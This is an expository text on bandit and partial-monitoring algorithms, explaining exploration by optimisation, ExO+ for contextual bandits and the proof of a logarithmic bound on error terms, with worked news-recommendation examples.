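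For full information and bandits, then, ExO has no better guarantee than the older methods, but it is a different algorithm. In a full-information game with two actions, η = 0.5 and w = (0.9, 0.1), the optimal q is about (0.897, 0.103), whereas Hedge would play w.

Two practical difficulties remain. The best η depends on opt*(η), which may be hard to compute. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore also give a version that adjusts η from round to round using the optimal values it has found so far, and its regret is of the same order. And the theorem concerns average regret, which can hide bad runs. Replacing the bias term by a constraint on an exponential average gives bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, such as order √(A·T·log(A/δ)) for bandits. (ExO+ is the counterpart for problems with contexts and policy classes.)

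### Why some games are harder

The coin game shows the difference between the two observability classes. Guessing heads is best if heads comes up more than three quarters of the time, guessing tails is best if heads comes up less than a quarter of the time, and looking is best in between. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at such a boundary, so looking is a neighbour of each guess, but the guesses are not neighbours of each other. A game is locally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours using only the signals from those two actions. The coin game is locally observable because every pair of neighbours includes looking.

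If the loss for looking is raised above 1/2, looking is never the best action, so the two guesses become neighbours. Neither guess produces a signal, but the learner can still compare them by looking, so the game is globally observable but not locally observable. Lattimore and Szepesvári computed the optimal value for different losses for looking and found that it rose abruptly at 1/2.

A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. With a nearly fair coin, each look now has a fixed amount more loss than a guess, so N looks add regret of order N. They determine the frequency of heads to within about 1/√N, so choosing the wrong guess can add regret of about T/√N over the run. The two amounts balance at N = T^(2/3). When looking has a loss of only 1/4, it is the best action against a nearly fair coin, so this problem does not arise.

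Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study a practical game of the harder type in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, the learner must choose between outputting a set of labels meant to contain the correct one and asking for the correct label. Their algorithm uses exponential weights and asks in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of the T rounds (1% when T is a million). Its expected regret is of order T^(2/3).

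Without the option to look, the learner in the coin game gets no signal that distinguishes a coin that always shows heads from one that always shows tails, so its regret is of order T. A classification theorem, proved by several groups over about a decade, shows that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a best achievable regret of order T^(1/2), T^(2/3) or T, or exactly zero when one action is always best.

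The general bound for locally observable games can be very loose. For the coin game at a price of 1/4, with A = 3, S = 2 and T = 100,000, it is about 11,900, while a direct calculation gives about 500. Suppose guessing heads has at least as much weight as guessing tails, and measure all losses relative to guessing heads. The estimate for heads is then always 0, so the large weight w(heads) adds nothing to the stability term. To choose q, we move probability from the opposite guesses to looking as before, then raise the probability of looking to η if it is still lower. Since q(look) is at least w(look) + 2·w(tails), the remaining weights cancel the factor 1/q(look) in the squared estimates. Using h(y) ≤ y² for y ≥ −1, this gives opt*(η) ≤ 9/16, so the regret is at most 1.5·√(T·log 3).

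In a general locally observable game, it is hard to write down a good q that works for every outcome. Lattimore and Szepesvári instead use a minimax theorem to swap the order of the players. If the adversary moves first and chooses a probability for each outcome, the learner knows which action is best on average and can move probability towards it through a chain of neighbours. This proves that a good solution exists, and the solver then has to find it. In earlier work, Lattimore and Szepesvári had used a similar swap for the whole game at once, which gave a regret bound of the same order but no algorithm.

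### Other regularisers and the information ratio

Exponential weights is one of a family of methods called mirror descent. Each method picks its next distribution by minimising the estimated loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. A function called the regulariser determines the penalty, and choosing negative entropy gives exponential weights. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (Lattimore and György, 2020) extended ExO to this family and connected it to the information ratio, a quantity from Bayesian statistics.

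Suppose the adversary draws the outcomes from a probability distribution that the learner knows. As Zimmert and Lattimore (2019), in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, informally define it, the information ratio in a round is

(expected regret in the round)² / (expected information gain in the round).

The information gain measures how much the observation is expected to change the learner's beliefs about which action is best. A small ratio means that the learner can have high regret in a round only if it learns a lot. If the ratio is at most ρ in every round and the learner gains information I_t in round t, then its regret in that round is at most √(ρ·I_t). The learner starts with limited uncertainty about the best action, so the total information it gains is at most some limit D, which is log A for the entropy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,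 the total regret over T rounds is at most √(ρ·D·T).

Researchers had also used this argument to prove bounds against adversaries, since the best achievable regret against an adversary equals the best achievable regret under the worst prior distribution. But such a proof only shows that a good algorithm exists. Zimmert and Lattimore found that bounds on the stability term imply bounds on the information ratio. Lattimore and György proved the more useful converse, that a bound on the information ratio limits the value of ExO's optimisation problem.

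The core of their proof is short. Again let the adversary commit first. Against a known distribution of outcomes, the learner can choose its estimator so that the objective for the round is at most its expected regret minus I/η, where I is the information gained. The regret is at most √(ρ·I), and

√(ρ·I) − I/η ≤ ρ·η/4 for every I ≥ 0.

Adding D/η for the regulariser and summing over rounds gives D/η + ρ·η·T/4. With the best η this equals √(ρ·D·T), exactly the Bayesian bound, but now for an explicit algorithm facing an adversary. (The decision-estimation coefficient, a related measure of difficulty, also subtracts a multiple of the information gained from the loss in a round.)

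For bandits, replacing the entropy with the regulariser −2·Σ_a √(w(a)) gives ρ = √A and D = 2·√A, so the regret is at most √(2·A·T), without a logarithm. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,410, compared with 2,150 for EXP3. The previous best bound for an efficient algorithm was larger by 48·A, so Lattimore and György call the improvement modest.

Running that algorithm took extra work because, if losses can be any number between 0 and 1, the estimator has to specify a value for each of infinitely many signals. Lattimore and György guessed that the learner could play q = w with an unbiased estimator, and found a formula for one after what they call "an extended Mathematica session".

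### Infinitely many outcomes

The classification into four rates applies only to games with finitely many outcomes. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, drops that restriction and replaces the square in the information ratio by a power λ. Let λ* be the threshold above which the ratio

(expected regret)^λ / (information gain)

stays bounded for every prior when the learner acts well. Lattimore proves that the best achievable regret grows as T^(1 − 1/λ*), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The familiar rates correspond to λ* = 2 and λ* = 3, but with infinitely many outcomes every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs in some game.

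A modified form of ExO achieves these rates, although for infinite games its optimisation problem is infinite-dimensional and Lattimore treats it mainly as a theoretical tool. It uses another regulariser, the logarithmic barrier, for which D is of order A·log T instead of log A. This does not change the exponent of T, but it would make the bound far worse when there are many alternatives, and Lattimore calls this a serious limitation.

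The same work considers a more lenient kind of regret, due to Rustichini, for games that are hopeless under the usual definition. It compares the learner with the best it could do if it knew only how often each signal occurs. In the coin game without looking, the best it could do is guess at random and lose half the time. Lattimore constructs a finite game with the exponent 4/7 under this kind of regret, although some researchers had speculated that finite games would again have only the usual exponents.

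In that game there are two unknown numbers, u and v, and the learner can play optimally once it knows the sign of either. Only actions with large, fixed regret give information about v, but some lower-regret actions give information about u, with regret of about |u| + |v| per play. The learner first plays every action about T^(4/7) times, which determines both numbers to within T^(−2/7). If neither sign is clear by then, each lower-regret action adds at most about T^(−2/7) regret per play, so the learner can play them T^(6/7) times and add only about T^(4/7) regret in total. That determines u to within T^(−3/7). If the sign of u is still unclear, choosing wrongly adds at most about T^(−3/7) regret per round, or T^(4/7) in total.

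### A linear version that is practical to run

In general, the hardest part of ExO's optimisation problem is the search over all possible estimators. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) avoids this search by assuming that losses and observations are linear. Each action a has a known feature vector f_a and a known matrix M_a. In each round t, the adversary picks a hidden vector θ_t. If the learner plays action a, its loss is the inner product of f_a and θ_t, and it observes M_aᵀθ_t. Setting M_a = f_a gives the linear bandit problem, in which the learner observes its loss.

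The learner estimates the hidden vector by

θ̂_t = Q(q)⁻¹·M_a·(observation), where Q(q) = Σ_a q(a)·M_a·M_aᵀ.

When Q(q) is invertible, averaging over the learner's draw gives exactly θ_t. When it isn't, a generalised inverse takes the inverse's place. Only q is left to optimise, so the learner chooses A probabilities instead of a function of every possible signal. As in the coin game, the scores are relative, here to the average feature vector under w. The resulting problem is convex and can be solved efficiently for many common sets of possible θ_t, such as balls.

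The regret is again of order √T in locally observable games and T^(2/3) in globally observable ones, with constants that are easier to interpret than in the earlier bounds. If the hidden vector has d dimensions, the locally observable bound is of order κ·√(d·T·log A), where κ measures how hard it is to reconstruct loss differences from the observations. For example, in a bandit problem where the learner sees only ε times its own loss plus 1 − ε times the average loss of all actions, the differences between actions are multiplied by ε, and the bound becomes (1/ε)·√(A·T·log A). Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

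The linear version is less general. It fixes the form of the estimator, so the guarantees based on the information ratio no longer apply. It also requires a finite number of actions and a set of possible vectors θ_t that fills a region with the full number of dimensions. Finite partial monitoring games can be written in linear form but often violate the condition on θ_t, so the linear version does not recover the best bounds for them.

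Computation becomes difficult again when there are contexts. Balagopalan and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm achieves the optimal rates for partial monitoring with contexts, but it has to solve a minimax problem in every round, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general. Their own method uses simpler exploration rules instead and still achieves the rates √T and T^(2/3). However, it assumes that outcomes are random given the context and that the learner has a class of models containing the true one.

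## How does the algorithm choose actions when there are contexts and a policy class?

ExO+ extends exploration by optimisation from single actions to policies, and its regret bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ rather than on average. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues introduced ExO+ in a general form in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022), and Erez and colleagues adapted it to contexts in 2026.

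### The 2022 version

In the general form, the learner picks a decision from a finite set in each round, and an adversary picks a model, which gives the probability of every observation after every decision. A decision can be as simple as which slot machine to play, or it can be a complete plan for an episode with many steps, in which case the observation is everything that happened in the episode. The adversary must choose from a model class that the learner knows. This class expresses prior knowledge, such as that the average reward is a linear function of some features.

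The adversary may react to the learner's earlier decisions. The learner therefore can't rely on estimating the model from data, as algorithms for stochastic settings often do, because it may meet each model only once. The existing regret bounds for the general form of ExO are also insufficient, because they apply to pseudo-regret, which can be much lower than the true regret when the adversary reacts.

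ExO+ keeps exponential weights over the decisions and doesn't estimate a model. In each round, it solves a minimax problem to choose both the distribution to play and a function that determines how the scores change after each possible observation.

To run this on the news site, we can treat each policy as a decision and the visitor's profile as part of the observation. The function then specifies how much the score of any policy π′ changes when the site follows policy π and gets a particular observation. The class of policies that use two facts each has about 1.9 million members, so there are more than three trillion pairs (π′, π), and the function needs a value for each pair and each possible observation.

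### Solving for one visitor at a time

Most of those values are redundant. Once the visitor has arrived, all policies that choose the same article have the same chance of a click, so the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish between them in that round. Erez and colleagues' algorithm therefore waits for the context and then solves a problem over the A actions. With ten articles and two possible results, click or no click, the function has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 values, however many policies there are. The algorithm still keeps a weight for every policy.

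Their version also uses two distributions over actions, q for playing and p for recommending, where the 2022 version has one. If only the final policy matters, the learner can try out articles it would not recommend. A site that cares about regret during the run has to set p = q, because its visitors see the articles it plays. Chen and Rakhlin (2025) had already given ExO+ both options in *Decision Making in Changing Environments*.

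The contextual version is for the stochastic setting. The algorithm has one parameter, a positive number γ, and works as follows.

1. Give every policy the share s_1(π) = 1/|Π|.
2. In round t, observe the context x_t. For each action a, add up the shares of all policies with π(x_t) = a. The total is w_t(a).
3. Solve the minimax problem below for w_t. The solution consists of the recommended distribution p_t, the played distribution q_t and the weight function ξ_t.
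4. Draw an action a_t from q_t and receive the observation o_t. In an ordinary bandit problem, o_t is the reward of a_t.
5. Multiply the share of every policy π by exp(ξ_t(π(x_t); a_t, o_t)), and rescale the shares so that they add up to 1. Return to step 2 until T rounds are over.

The number ξ(b; a, o) is how much the score of action b changes if the learner plays a and observes o. EXP4 follows the same steps but replaces step 3 with a fixed formula. It sets p = q = w, and it sets ξ(b; a, o) to −η times the observed loss divided by w(a) if b = a, and to 0 otherwise.

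### The objective

Let M be a model for the current visitor, meaning a distribution of the observation for each action, and let f_M(a) be the average reward of action a under M. Let a* be a comparison action. The objective is

Γ(p, q, ξ; M, a*) = Σ_a p(a)·(f_M(a*) − f_M(a)) − γ·Err,

where the error term is

Err = E[1 − exp(ξ(b; a, o) − ξ(a*; a, o))].

The average in Err is over the action a that the learner plays, drawn from q; the observation o, drawn from M given a; and b, drawn from w. The learner chooses p, q and ξ to minimise the largest value of Γ over all M and a*.

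The sum in front is the regret of the recommendation p, which is how much more reward a* would bring on average. The played distribution q appears only in Err, which measures how much the observation is expected to help the comparison policy.

To see this, take a policy π* with π*(x_t) = a*. The update multiplies its share by exp(ξ(a*; a, o)), and rescaling divides the result by the average of exp(ξ(b; a, o)) over b. The exponential in Err, averaged over b, is therefore the old share of π* divided by its new share:

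Err = 1 − E[s_t(π*) / s_{t+1}(π*)].

If the share of π* is sure to double, Err is 1/2. If it is sure to halve, Err is −1. If doubling and halving are equally likely, Err is 1 − (½ × ½ + ½ × 2) = −1/4, so random changes to the shares lower Err even when they are balanced. Err is always below 1 but has no lower bound, so a small chance of a drastic loss of share can outweigh any likely gain.

If the worst-case value of Γ in a round is v, the regret of p_t in that round is at most v + γ·Err. The recommendation can be much worse than a* only if the comparison policy is gaining share. This cannot continue for long, because the policy's share starts at 1/|Π| and never exceeds 1. Erez and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error terms of all rounds add up to at most 2·log(|Π|/δ).

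### What the adversary may choose

The inner maximisation ranges over every M in the model class and every action a* because the learner doesn't know the current visitor's reward distribution or which action the best policy in Π would choose for this visitor. Preparing for every combination covers the true one, whether or not there is a real opponent.

The adversary in this calculation knows w, p, q and ξ, but it must fix M and a* before the learner draws its action. It may choose any M in the model class, which must be convex in the contextual version, meaning that any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed. For ordinary bandits, the class can contain every reward distribution on [0, 1]. A smaller class restricts the adversary and can lower the value of the problem, which is how Erez and colleagues use the knowledge that few actions are rewarded.

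The adversary chooses a* separately from M, so a* need not be the best action under M. This separation is needed because the best policy in a limited class will choose the wrong article for some visitors. If that policy shows politics to everyone over a certain age, it also shows politics to older visitors who only read about sports. Regret still compares the learner with the policy on those visitors.

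### Why the objective contains an exponential

The three terms of the original ExO objective (extra loss, bias and stability) reappear in Γ if the score changes are small. Let ξ be η times an estimated reward, let γ = 1/η, and let d = ξ(a*; a, o) − ξ(b; a, o) be the amount by which the comparison action gains on b. Since 1 − e^(−d) is close to d − d²/2,

−γ·Err ≈ −(estimated regret of w against a*) + (1/(2η))·E[d²].

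Adding the true regret of p gives the difference between a true regret and an estimated regret. When p = q, this difference equals the sum of the old extra loss and the old bias, with a* as the comparison action. The squared term replaces the stability term.

The old stability term, however, weights each action's squared loss estimate by w, so even an extreme estimate hardly affects the objective if exponential weights gives that action almost no weight. In Err, the comparison action's score enters every difference, whatever its weight.

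In the unlucky runs of EXP3, a visit with probability 1/100,000 added 50,000 to the estimated loss of article 1. This estimator has zero bias, and its stability term in that round, with q = w and η = 0.0026, is about 0.000005, so the old objective barely penalises it. In ExO+, with article 1 as a*, the visit would multiply the weight of article 1 by about e^(−132). Even after multiplying by the probability of the visit, the average exponential is around 10^52, and Γ is larger still. No solution of the minimax problem can have such a ξ, because setting ξ = 0 everywhere makes Err zero and keeps Γ at or below 1.

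Foster and colleagues describe the exponential as a penalty for overestimating rewards under the weights or underestimating the reward of the comparison decision. Its exact form comes from their proof, which, like Neu's proof for EXP4-IX, applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of a sum. This leaves the logarithm of an average exponential in each round, which the inequality log y ≤ y − 1 bounds above by −Err.

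The result is less restrictive than requiring accurate estimates, because the function ξ does not have to estimate anything. As in the earlier ExO, only differences between scores matter.

Lattimore and Szepesvári's high-probability version of ExO uses a different tail bound, which depends on how large the estimates can get. Foster and colleagues avoid an explicit dependence on this maximum, and they can relate the value of their minimax problem to the decision-estimation coefficient. They consider it unclear whether a similar relation holds for the earlier version with general models.

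### One round by hand

Suppose there are four policies, each with a share of 1/4, and two articles, sports and politics. For the first visitor, π₁, π₂ and π₃ choose sports and π₄ chooses politics. Adding up the shares gives w(sports) = 0.75 and w(politics) = 0.25.

We use a simple solution with γ = 2.4 instead of the optimal one. The site recommends p = w and plays each article with probability 1/2. For the article shown, ξ is log 1.5 if the visitor clicks and −log 1.5 if not. For the other article, ξ is always 0. Each policy that chose the article shown therefore has its weight multiplied by 1.5 after a click and divided by 1.5 otherwise.

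Let π₄ be the comparison policy, so that a* is politics. Suppose a visitor like this clicks on politics with probability 0.6 and on sports with probability 0.2. There are four possible results.

| Article shown | Click | Probability | Exponential, averaged over b | New share of π₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sports | yes | 0.1 | 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.375 | 0.182 |
| sports | no | 0.4 | 0.75 ÷ 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.333 |
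| politics | yes | 0.3 | 0.75 ÷ 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.333 |
| politics | no | 0.2 | 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.375 | 0.182 |

The exponential is 0.75 with probability 0.7 and 1.375 with probability 0.3, so its average is 0.9375 and

Err = 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625.

The recommendation brings 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3 clicks on average, against 0.6 for politics. Its regret is 0.3, and

Γ = 0.3 − 2.4 × 0.0625 = 0.15.

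The adversary can also change the click probabilities. If D is the probability of a click on politics minus that of a click on sports, the regret against politics is 0.75·D, and the same calculation as in the table gives Err = 0.3125·D − 0.0625. Γ is the regret minus 2.4·Err, so the terms with D cancel and Γ is 0.15 for every D.

For instance, if the two probabilities are swapped, sports becomes the better article while π₄ still chooses politics. The regret against π₄ is −0.3, because the recommendation does better than π₄ for this visitor. Err is −0.1875, because π₄ tends to lose share, and Γ is again −0.3 + 0.45 = 0.15. If both articles are equally popular, there is no regret and nothing to learn, and the 0.15 comes entirely from random changes to the shares.

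With sports as the comparison action, Γ is 0.05 for all click probabilities. The worst case for this p, q and ξ is therefore 0.15, and the worst case for the optimal solution is no higher. If the site never updated its weights and kept recommending w, the worst case would be 0.75, which occurs when everyone clicks on politics and nobody clicks on sports.

These weight changes are large because γ is small. At γ = 100, multiplying and dividing by about 1.01 has the same cancelling effect, and the worst case falls to about 0.004. The disadvantage of a large γ is that the regret bound also includes γ times the sum of the error terms.

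Suppose that the site draws politics and the visitor clicks. The weight of π₄ rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the others stay at 0.25. After rescaling, the shares are

| Policy | Choice | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | sports | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| π₂ | sports | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| π₃ | sports | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| π₄ | politics | 0.25 | 0.333 |

If π₃ and π₄ choose politics for the second visitor and the other two choose sports, then w(politics) is 0.222 + 0.333, or about 0.556. The site solves a new minimax problem for this w. If the visitor clicks on politics again, the weights of π₃ and π₄ grow by the same factor.

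### The policy that comes out at the end

During the run, the algorithm computes a recommendation only for the visitor who has just arrived. A policy has to work for any context, so Erez and colleagues define the recommendation of round t for every context x. Take the shares s_t from the start of that round, add up the shares of the policies that choose each action at x, and solve the minimax problem for the resulting w. Call the recommended distribution P_t(x). The output policy averages these over all rounds:

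π̂(x) = (1/T)·Σ_t P_t(x).

Suppose, in the example, that the run ends after two rounds and the site keeps using the simple rule p = w. A new visitor arrives for whom only π₄ chooses politics. Politics has probability 0.25 under the shares from the start of round 1 and 0.333 under those from the start of round 2. The output policy averages the two, so it shows politics with probability 0.292. The site's observation in round 2 doesn't affect this result, because the output policy uses only the shares from the start of each of the T rounds, and that observation changes the shares only after the last round.

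An equivalent way to use the output is to pick one of the T rounds at random for each new visitor and follow that round's recommendation. The first round, when all policies still have equal shares, has as much influence as the last because the guarantee limits only the total regret of the recommendations over the run. The recommendation in any particular round, including the last, could be bad. The average reward of the output policy on a fresh context is the mean of the average rewards of P_1, …, P_T, so a bound on their total regret, divided by T, bounds the regret of the output policy.

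The output policy is random and usually not a member of Π. It can mix the choices of many policies in proportions that differ between contexts. Using it also takes a lot of computation, since every new visitor requires solving T minimax problems, one for each set of shares.

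## Why does the total error grow only with the logarithm of the class size?

The guarantees for ExO+ depend on a lemma about its error terms. Write Err_t(π) for the error term of round t when the comparison action is π(x_t), the action that policy π chooses for the current visitor. Erez and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Err_1(π) + Err_2(π) + … + Err_T(π) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ) for every policy π in Π.

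At δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 19.9 for 2^10 policies and 33.7 for 2^20, so multiplying the number of policies by 1,024 adds only 13.9. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds or actions. A single error term can be close to 1, so without this bound the sum over 100,000 rounds could be close to 100,000.

The proof follows an argument by Foster and colleagues. It first bounds how much share a policy can gain over the whole run, then shows that a policy rarely gains much less than its error terms predict.

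### How far a policy's share can rise

Write ξ_t(π) for ξ_t(π(x_t); a_t, o_t), the amount by which round t changes the score of π. Let

L_t(π) = log( Σ_π′ s_t(π′)·exp(ξ_t(π′)) ) − ξ_t(π).

(The letter L no longer stands for a loss.) The sum inside the logarithm is the number by which the algorithm divides when it rescales the shares. The new share of π is s_t(π)·exp(ξ_t(π)) divided by that number, so

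L_t(π) = log( s_t(π) / s_{t+1}(π) ).

L_t(π) is negative if π's share grows in round t and positive if it shrinks. For example, L_t(π) is −log 2 if the share doubles.

When we add up the rounds, all the shares in between cancel, as in the telescoping argument for EXP4, and only the first and the last remain:

Σ_t L_t(π) = log( s_1(π) / s_{T+1}(π) ).

The first share is 1/|Π| and the last is at most 1. Therefore

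−Σ_t L_t(π) ≤ log|Π|.

This inequality involves no probability. It holds in every run, whatever the visitors do.

In the earlier example with four policies, suppose the site shows politics to the first two visitors and both click. The shares then change as follows.

| Policy | Share at the start | Share after two rounds | −(L_1 + L_2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.25 | 0.174 | −0.363 |
| π₂ | 0.25 | 0.174 | −0.363 |
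| π₃ | 0.25 | 0.261 | 0.043 |
| π₄ | 0.25 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

The limit is log 4, about 1.386, and a policy would need all the weight to reach it. Erez and colleagues derive the limit from a slightly stronger fact, that the average of exp(−Σ_t L_t(π)) over the class is exactly 1 in every run. The average is 1 because each exponential is |Π| times the policy's final share of the weight, and the final shares add up to 1.

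### Comparing the gains with the error terms

Before the learner draws its action in round t, the past and the current context determine the shares, the played distribution q_t and the weight function ξ_t. Only the action and the observation are still random. The average of exp(L_t(π)) over these two is the average ratio of the old share to the new share, which equals 1 − Err_t(π).

Now divide exp(L_t(π)) by its own average:

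R_t(π) = exp(L_t(π)) / (1 − Err_t(π)).

This ratio has an average of 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In the first round of the example, with click probabilities of 0.6 for politics and 0.2 for sports, the old share of π₄ divided by its new share was 0.75 with probability 0.7 and 1.375 with probability 0.3. Dividing both values by their average, 0.9375, shows that R_1(π₄) is 0.8 with probability 0.7 and about 1.467 with probability 0.3. Its average is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.467 = 1.

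The product R_1(π)·R_2(π)·…·R_T(π) also has an average of 1, even if the factors aren't independent. If we fix everything that happened before the last draw, the first T − 1 factors are known numbers and the last factor has an average of 1, so removing it doesn't change the average of the product. We can then remove the other factors one at a time in the same way.

If the product is above 1, π gained less share than its error terms predicted. If it is below 1, π gained more. Suppose the second visitor in the example has the same click probabilities as the first. The two error terms of π₄ are then 0.0625 and 0.037. With two clicks on politics, the factors are 0.8 and 0.885 and their product is 0.71, so π₄ gained more share than predicted.

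By Markov's inequality, the product for a given policy reaches |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. With 1,024 policies and δ = 0.05, this means that a quantity with an average of 1 reaches 20,480. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all |Π| policies, which gives δ. Taking logarithms, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

Σ_t L_t(π) − Σ_t log(1 − Err_t(π)) ≤ log(|Π|/δ).

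Now move the first sum to the right-hand side, where the telescoping result limits it:

−Σ_t log(1 − Err_t(π)) ≤ log|Π| + log(|Π|/δ).

The last step uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). Taking logarithms turns it into x ≤ −log(1 − x) for every x below 1, and error terms are always below 1. Hence

Σ_t Err_t(π) ≤ log|Π| + log(|Π|/δ) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ),

which proves the lemma. Little is lost in the last step when the error terms are small. For an error term of 0.0625, for example, −log(1 − x) is 0.0645. The middle expression is somewhat better than the stated bound because it contains log(1/δ) only once. It gives 16.9 instead of 19.9 for 2^10 policies, and 30.7 instead of 33.7 for 2^20.

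The proof assumes nothing about where the contexts come from. The reward distribution may also change from round to round, even in response to the learner's earlier actions, so Foster and colleagues can use the same argument against an adaptive adversary. The proof also doesn't use the fact that q_t and ξ_t solve a minimax problem. The lemma holds for any rule that fixes them before the draw, including EXP4's formulas.

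The bound also holds for all rounds simultaneously. A gambler who stops as soon as the fortune reaches |Π|/δ still has an average fortune of 1 at the end, so by Markov's inequality the chance that the fortune ever gets that high is at most δ/|Π|.

### The two sources of log|Π|

The first log|Π| comes from the uniform starting weights. Foster and colleagues obtain it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here the first distribution puts all its weight on the comparison policy, and the second is uniform over the class.

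The second log|Π| comes from the union bound, which we need only if the bound has to hold for all policies at once. For a single comparison policy π* fixed in advance, we can apply Markov's inequality with failure probability δ instead of δ/|Π|. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t Err_t(π*) ≤ log|Π| + log(1/δ) = log(|Π|/δ).

This is half the original bound, or about 9.9 for 2^10 policies and 16.9 for 2^20.

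"Fixed in advance" means that the choice of π* doesn't depend on the run, though nobody has to know which policy it is. In the stochastic setting, the policy with the highest average reward counts as fixed, because the distribution of visitors determines it. The policy that happened to collect the most clicks in this run does not count, and neither does the best policy against an adversary who reacts to the learner.

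Someone who picks the comparison policy after the run can pick the one with the worst luck. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the product for each of 1,024 policies is close to 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and close to 0 otherwise, so its average is about 1. A policy fixed in advance has the large product in only about one run in 1,024, but if the products are independent, at least one policy has it in about 63% of runs.

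The first log|Π| remains even when no luck is involved. Suppose the share of one policy out of 1,024 is certain to grow by 1% in every round. Its error term in each round is then 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.0099. After 696 rounds, the policy has nearly all the weight, and its error terms add up to about 6.9, which is nearly log 1,024. A policy that starts with a small share can grow for many rounds, with a positive error term in each.

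### Unequal starting weights

The starting shares don't have to be equal. Let s_1(π) be any positive numbers that add up to 1, chosen before the run. The share of π can now grow at most by a factor of 1/s_1(π), so the telescoping step gives

−Σ_t L_t(π) ≤ log(1/s_1(π)).

The failure probability can be divided up in the same proportions. Allow policy π to fail with probability δ·s_1(π), which means using the threshold 1/(δ·s_1(π)) in Markov's inequality. These probabilities still add up to δ. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

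Σ_t Err_t(π) ≤ 2·log(1/s_1(π)) + log(1/δ).

This is the middle expression from before when the starting weights are equal. Otherwise, each policy has its own bound, which is lower for policies with more starting weight.

The news site could use this to favour simple policies. Suppose it gives half of the starting weight to the ten policies that always show the same article, and spreads the other half evenly over the roughly 1.9 million policies that use two facts about the visitor. The table shows the bounds for δ = 0.05.

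| Comparison policy | Equal weights | Half the weight on the ten simple policies |
|---|---|---|
| always shows the same article | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| uses two facts | 31.9 | 33.3 |

The bound falls by nearly 23 if one of the simple policies is the best, and otherwise rises by only 2·log 2, or about 1.4. The rise is 2·log 2 because halving a policy's weight adds log 2 to log(1/s_1(π)), which appears twice in the bound.

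Unequal weights also allow infinite classes, as long as the policies can be listed as π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. Giving πₖ the weight 1/(k·(k + 1)) makes the weights add up to 1, which equal positive weights can't do on an infinite list. At δ = 0.05, the bound is then 4.4 for the first policy, 30.6 for the thousandth and 58.3 for the millionth. The bound grows without limit along the list, so the designer should put the most plausible policies first.

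Chen and Rakhlin prove a version for groups of policies. Let E be a set of policies whose starting weights add up to s_1(E). With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one policy in E satisfies

−Σ_t log(1 − Err_t(π)) ≤ 2·log(1/s_1(E)) + 2·log(1/δ).

The left-hand side is at least as large as the sum of the error terms, so the same bound applies to that sum. The set E may depend on everything that happened during the run.

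This is useful when a class contains many similar policies. Suppose each policy shows politics to visitors above a certain age and sports to everyone else, and the class has one policy for each of 30,000 possible age limits, measured in days. With equal weights and δ = 0.05, the bound for any single policy is 26.6. But if the thousand policies with age limits nearest the best one do almost as well, we can take them as E. Their total weight is 1/30, and the bound for at least one of them is 12.8. Measuring age in hours would make both the class and E 24 times larger, so this bound would stay the same.

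Chen and Rakhlin's proof doesn't use the union bound. It starts from two quantities that both have an average of 1 when we average over the run and over the policies, weighted by their starting shares. One is the product of the factors R_t(π), and the other is exp(−Σ_t L_t(π)). When we multiply them, the terms L_t(π) cancel, and the result is

exp(−Σ_t log(1 − Err_t(π))).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average of the square root of this expression is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted average of the square roots over the policies is then at most 1/δ in the actual run. If every policy in E violated the bound, each square root in E would be larger than 1/(δ·s_1(E)), and E alone would contribute more than 1/δ to the weighted average, which contradicts this limit.

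If E contains a single policy and the starting weights are equal, the result is 2·log(|Π|/δ) for every policy at once, as in Erez and colleagues' lemma. So replacing the union bound with an average does not by itself remove the second log|Π|.

### Why the weight function needs no limit

Many proofs about sums of random terms use Azuma's or Freedman's inequality, and both require a number B that no term can exceed in size. Azuma's inequality concerns terms that have an average of zero given the past. With probability at least 1 − δ, their sum is at most

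B·√(2T·log(1/δ)).

Freedman's inequality also uses the variance. In a form that Erez and colleagues take from Beygelzimer and colleagues, the sum is at most

V/B + B·log(1/δ),

where V adds up the variances of the terms, each calculated given the past.

Suppose that in each of 100,000 rounds a score has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing by 132, as in the unlucky runs of EXP3. At δ = 0.05, Azuma's inequality bounds the sum at about 102,000 above its average. Freedman's inequality lowers this bound to about 530 because such large changes are rare, but it still requires a known limit on the size of any change, here 132.

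For some algorithms a suitable B is easy to find. Erez and colleagues use Freedman's inequality to analyse a second algorithm, which mixes in enough random exploration that no term exceeds 2A, or 20 with ten articles. ExO+, however, gets its weight function from an optimisation problem, and nothing in the algorithm limits how large the values of ξ can be.

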